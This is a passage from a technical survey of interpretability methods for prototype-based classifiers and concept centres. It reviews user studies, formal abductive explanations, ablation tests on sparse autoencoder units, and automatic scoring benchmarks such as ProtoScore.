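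In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) measured how common such mismatches are. They trained six kinds of prototype network on photographs of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and related animals, and included ACE for comparison. For each photograph, they paired the prototypes that mattered most to the classification with the patches they matched. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared two pairs at a time and chose the one whose marked regions were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". In a separate task, workers judged whether a prototype by itself marked a relevant and identifying part of the subject.

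| Method | Prototype makes sense by itself | Prototype and patch are similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% |

People can therefore understand a prototype and still not see why the network matched it to a particular patch. The gap is largest for ProtoTree, whose prototypes were among the clearest but whose matches convinced people only about a third of the time. TesNet came first on both measures. It describes each class with concept vectors at right angles to one another instead of separate points, but its training also differs from ProtoPNet's, so its lead isn't clear evidence that directions work better than centres.

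The ACE result does not necessarily contradict ACE's own user study, in which participants found the odd image out 99% of the time, because the tasks differ. Five pictures of vehicle parts can be more like one another than like a sixth picture of grass, even if few people would call any two of the five similar. To interpret the percentages in the right-hand column, we would also need to know how often workers accept randomly paired patches.

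### Attempts to close the gap

A similarity score doesn't show whether two patches match in colour, shape or texture. With the balls of Ma and colleagues, viewers have more patches to compare but still have to work out the common feature themselves. Elhadri and colleagues describe LucidPPN, a network that processes colour separately from shape and texture, so that an explanation can show how much of a match comes from colour. Researchers can also edit the photograph, for example by changing its colours, and check whether the prototype still matches.

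The pixels that ProtoPNet marks may not be the ones that produced the score, so other remedies try to correct the marking. ProtoPFaith divides the score among the pixels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total according to each part's contribution. Another method adds a training penalty if the marked region changes when everything outside the matching part is hidden.

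Neither kind of correction would make a network ignore JPEG marks, which requires different training. Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training, which includes photographs with crafted noise, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training photographs. They found that these made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. PIP-Net adds a training term meant to bring the network's similarity closer to people's. Some methods use human feedback. With ProtoPDebug, users flag prototypes that depend on irrelevant features, and further training discourages the network from learning those prototypes again. This helps only if people can recognise the fault in the pictures, and it can lower accuracy if the network relies on useful features that people don't expect. Elhadri and colleagues regard the gap between human and network similarity as unresolved.

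### How many distances settle a prediction

Even an obvious match may not determine the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a five-prototype network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
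| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying the scores by the weights gives 115 for royal and 47 for emperor. The royal beak is the strongest match, so an explanation that names only the top prototype would be "because it has a royal beak". Another photograph could have the same scores except for 6 on the emperor beak and 7 on the emperor neck patch. The royal beak would still be the strongest match, at 8, but the network would predict emperor by 137 to 115. The same explanation fits both photographs, so it can't be enough to explain either prediction.

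An abductive latent explanation is a list of facts about an activation that guarantees its predicted class, so any other activation with the same facts must get the same class. One version lists prototype scores from the highest down until they guarantee the prediction. If we know only that the highest score is 8, for the royal beak, the other four could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and emperor could win. If we add that the next highest is 3, for the emperor neck patch, the remaining three can't exceed 3. The worst case for royal is then 3 for the emperor beak, 3 for the black back and white belly, and 0 for the royal crest. Royal still wins by 95 to 81, so these two scores are enough to guarantee the prediction.

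A fact about an emperor prototype completes the guarantee. Because that prototype counts against the prediction, an explanation that listed only the matches in favour of royal would leave the fact out. All four scores are needed for the puffin and gull photograph, because gull wins by so little that even a modest change in the lowest score could reverse the result.

A more compact version uses the distances between patches and prototypes. The distances between prototypes are fixed after training. If a patch lies 1 unit from one prototype, and a second prototype lies 5 units from the first, then by the triangle inequality the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. A single distance therefore limits the patch's similarity to every prototype. Two distances can narrow the range further. With two prototypes 5 units apart, a patch that is 3 units from one and 4 from the other must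 lie 2.4 units from a known point on the line between them.

The algorithm adds distances until they guarantee the prediction, then removes any that are unnecessary. Every fact in the final list is needed for the guarantee, although a different list could be shorter. Soria and colleagues applied both versions to networks that started with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of facts needed.

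| Dataset | Scores, correct predictions | Scores, incorrect predictions | Distances, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | none in sample | 6.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 |
| CUB birds | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 |

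A prototype's score is more informative than a single distance, because it also implies that no other patch matches that prototype better. Each bird photograph has 49 patches, so the 217 scores for the birds amount to more than 10,000 facts about individual patches, compared with 671 distances. Even 671 distances are far too many for a person to read. For incorrect predictions on the birds, the guarantee needed all 98,000 distances between 2,000 prototypes and 49 patches. A large list could therefore serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

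Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks. The averages don't quite establish this, because correctly classified cars needed 12.3 scores on average and ten could have been enough for many. The guarantee is also very strict, because it covers every combination of scores within the limits, including ones that no photograph could produce.

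Davoodi and colleagues used a weaker test. They kept only a photograph's highest-scoring prototypes, discarded the other scores, and checked whether the network made the same prediction. In the penguin example, the royal beak passes this test by itself, by 80 to 0, although it doesn't guarantee the prediction. ProtoPNet usually needed relatively few prototypes to pass. ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes among classes, usually had no short explanation even by this weaker standard. It made the same prediction only 12% of the time with its top ten prototypes and 39% of the time with 100 of its 202.

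Davoodi and colleagues then showed people the top ten prototypes for photographs that had passed the test with ten prototypes, and asked them to guess the network's prediction. People guessed correctly 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool. But each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could have done well by counting the class numbers without looking at the birds. The ProtoPNet result is therefore good evidence that people can follow how the network combines its scores, but not that they can see why a patch received a particular score.

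### Removing, replacing and moving

To find out whether a network uses the information a centre represents, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. They can remove the concept, replace it with another, or move the activation towards a centre.

Removing a concept can lower performance even if the network doesn't rely on that concept, as when Garg and colleagues removed an unrelated code. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They looked for SAE units in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words, and the model has to give the label of the set that appears in a list. Removing nine units lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine other units that were active about as often and as strongly,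 accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 trials.

Removing the chosen units did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest difference was 95.7% versus 98.3%. A similar control for a concept centre would be to remove other centres from the same layer, matched for length and number of assigned activations.

Removal can also have no effect even though the network uses the concept, because the same information may be available elsewhere. There is also no single obvious way to remove a centre. VQLC's test subtracts the direction of the concept vector, but a researcher could equally move the activation to the average of the whole layer, and the two changes can have different effects.

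Replacement is more specific because the researcher predicts a particular new answer. In the RAVEL tests on places, transferring the part of Tokyo's activation that represents the country into the Paris activation should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language. Random damage would hardly ever produce that combination. A researcher could test centres this way by subtracting the centroid of the Paris activation's region from that activation and adding the centroid of the Tokyo activation's region. Success would show that later layers can use the difference between the two centroids, but not that they respond to closeness, because adding that difference just moves the activation in one direction.

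Moving an activation towards a centre comes closest to testing whether position matters. Shafran and colleagues found that moving towards a centroid made the model write about the expected concept, but the direction of the move could explain this even if closeness to the centroid doesn't matter. A better test would approach the centre from opposite sides. Suppose a centre lies at 5 on a line, and one activation starts at 2 and another at 8. Both explanations predict that moving from 2 to 5 should strengthen the concept. Moving from 8 to 5 should also strengthen it if position matters, but should weaken it if direction does. Both activations should start among those that real inputs produce, since a network can behave unpredictably outside that range.

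### Where an activation is and what happens to it next

These tests are necessary because an activation's position alone doesn't show how the later layers use it. Suppose the activations for two concepts cluster tightly around (1, 0) and (1, 5), and the next layer ignores the second coordinate. A nearest-centre rule would separate the concepts perfectly, but the coordinate that separates them would have no effect on the prediction.

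*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, published in April 2026, makes this objection to any method that looks for concepts in activations alone, including concept directions. It proposes comparing inputs by how the network behaves near each one. The method uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. Adding up the table's rows gives a vector called a centroid, although it is not the average of a cluster. For a layer of ReLU units, this centroid is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are switched on, as in the power diagrams of Balestriero and colleagues.

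For example, suppose a layer has two ReLU units that compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. At (2, 1.9), both units are on, and the centroid is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). At (2, 2.1), the second unit is off, so the centroid is (1, 1). These two activations are only 0.2 apart, but the layer processes them differently. The activations (2, 1) and (200, 1) are far apart but share the centroid (2, 0).

The most relevant experiment used small pictures of clothing. The researchers gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how closely the colour matched the type of garment. They trained networks to name the garment, then trained linear classifiers to identify the colour from either the activations or the centroids. The classifiers using activations succeeded even when the colours were random and therefore useless for the task, while those using centroids succeeded only to the extent that colour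 helped to identify the garment. This is good evidence that an activation can contain information the network has no use for, and that the centroids leave out much of it.

The centroids can also miss information that the network uses, because adding up the rows of the Jacobian lets effects cancel. If a concept raises one class score by 1 and lowers another by 1, its total effect is zero and it doesn't appear in the centroid, even though it could decide the prediction. The hypothesis also describes concepts as directions among the centroids. It offers a way to check whether the network processes activations assigned to the same centre similarly, but it therefore doesn't make a nearest-centre explanation an account of what the network does.

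### Comparing effects on the output

A July 2026 study by Hoang and colleagues follows the processing all the way to the output. For each prompt in which an SAE unit was active, the researchers ran the model twice, once with the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and once with the same reconstruction minus that unit. Subtracting the results gives the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary. They repeated this for up to 64 prompts per unit and compared the directions of the changes. If *vᵢ* is the change for prompt *i*, scaled to length 1, and there are *n* prompts, the average agreement is

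(1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σᵢ Σₖ *vᵢ·vₖ*, leaving out the pairs with *i* = *k*

This is 1 if the unit always has the same kind of effect. It is −1/3 if two of three changes point one way and the third points the opposite way.

Consistent effects were rare, even among units that help to change the country in RAVEL, where a stable effect would be most plausible. Across three SAEs, 10,632 of these units were active in enough prompts to analyse, but only 25 had effects that stayed in one direction. Between 14% and 36% of the units, depending on the SAE, had effects that mostly stayed within a few dimensions. For tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier, only three of 239 units had effects that stayed in one direction, and another three had effects that stayed within a few dimensions.

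A unit with an inconsistent effect can still have a clear role. For example, a unit that helps with copying should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another. The comparison also weights equal logit changes the same for tokens the model would never choose as for leading candidates, which may make some effects look less consistent than they are. The study covers only one layer of one fairly small model.

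Hoang and colleagues tested SAE units, but the same difficulty applies to concept centres. Two activations can be equally close to a centre and still affect the output differently, because later layers combine them with information from different prompts. Researchers could run the same analysis on a centre by moving each activation in its region to the layer's average and comparing how the output changes.

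### Scoring prototypes automatically

User studies and causal tests take time, so some researchers have looked for measures they can compute from the prototypes and activations. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, propose ProtoScore, a benchmark for prototypes that represent whole inputs. They designed it mainly for time series, such as heartbeat recordings. It averages nine measures, each meant to run from 0 to 1.

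| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How often an input and its prototype get the same predicted class |
| Consistency | How close the prototypes stay when the network is retrained |
| Continuity | How little the nearest prototype changes when the input has random noise |
| Contrastivity | How far apart the prototypes are |
| Covariate complexity | How well the prototypes fit their clusters, by silhouette score |
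| Compactness | How few prototypes there are |
| Confidence | How close inputs are to their nearest prototypes |
| Input completeness | What share of clusters have a prototype near their centroid |
| Cohesion of latent space | How well separated the clusters are, by silhouette score |

Correctness is the measure that comes closest to testing whether the nearest prototype determines the prediction. Unlike Soria and colleagues' guarantee, it requires agreement only on average over the dataset. On a set of heartbeat recordings, it ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 for ten networks that used two different prototype methods. A high score doesn't show that the prototype caused the prediction, because an input and its prototype can belong to the same class for other reasons.

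The continuity test uses random noise, so it doesn't cover noise crafted deliberately, like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Eight of the ten heartbeat networks scored at least 0.95, but a deliberate change of the same size might still move an input to a different prototype.

Monke and colleagues started from an existing list of 12 properties that explanations should have and left out five. They excluded coherence, which is whether an explanation makes sense given what people already know, and context, which is whether it suits the user's needs, because both require user studies. They considered controllability inapplicable because users can't usually adjust current prototype models. They left out composition, the way an explanation is presented, because it doesn't depend on the prototype method. They treated completeness as guaranteed because the prototypes are part of the model that makes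 the prediction. That is reasonable for the full model with all its prototypes and weights, but the few prototypes that a user sees aren't guaranteed to be a complete explanation, as the penguin example shows.

Several of the measures also depend on the scale of the activation space. Confidence, for instance, is exp(−*d*), where *d* is the average distance from an input to its nearest prototype. Halving every distance would raise a confidence score of 0.36 to 0.60 and halve contrastivity, although each input would keep the same nearest prototype.

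The average can also hide a serious weakness. One of the heartbeat networks scored 1.00 for correctness but 0 for input completeness, because none of its prototypes was close enough to the middle of a cluster to represent it. Its total was still 0.59, not far below the highest total of 0.68.
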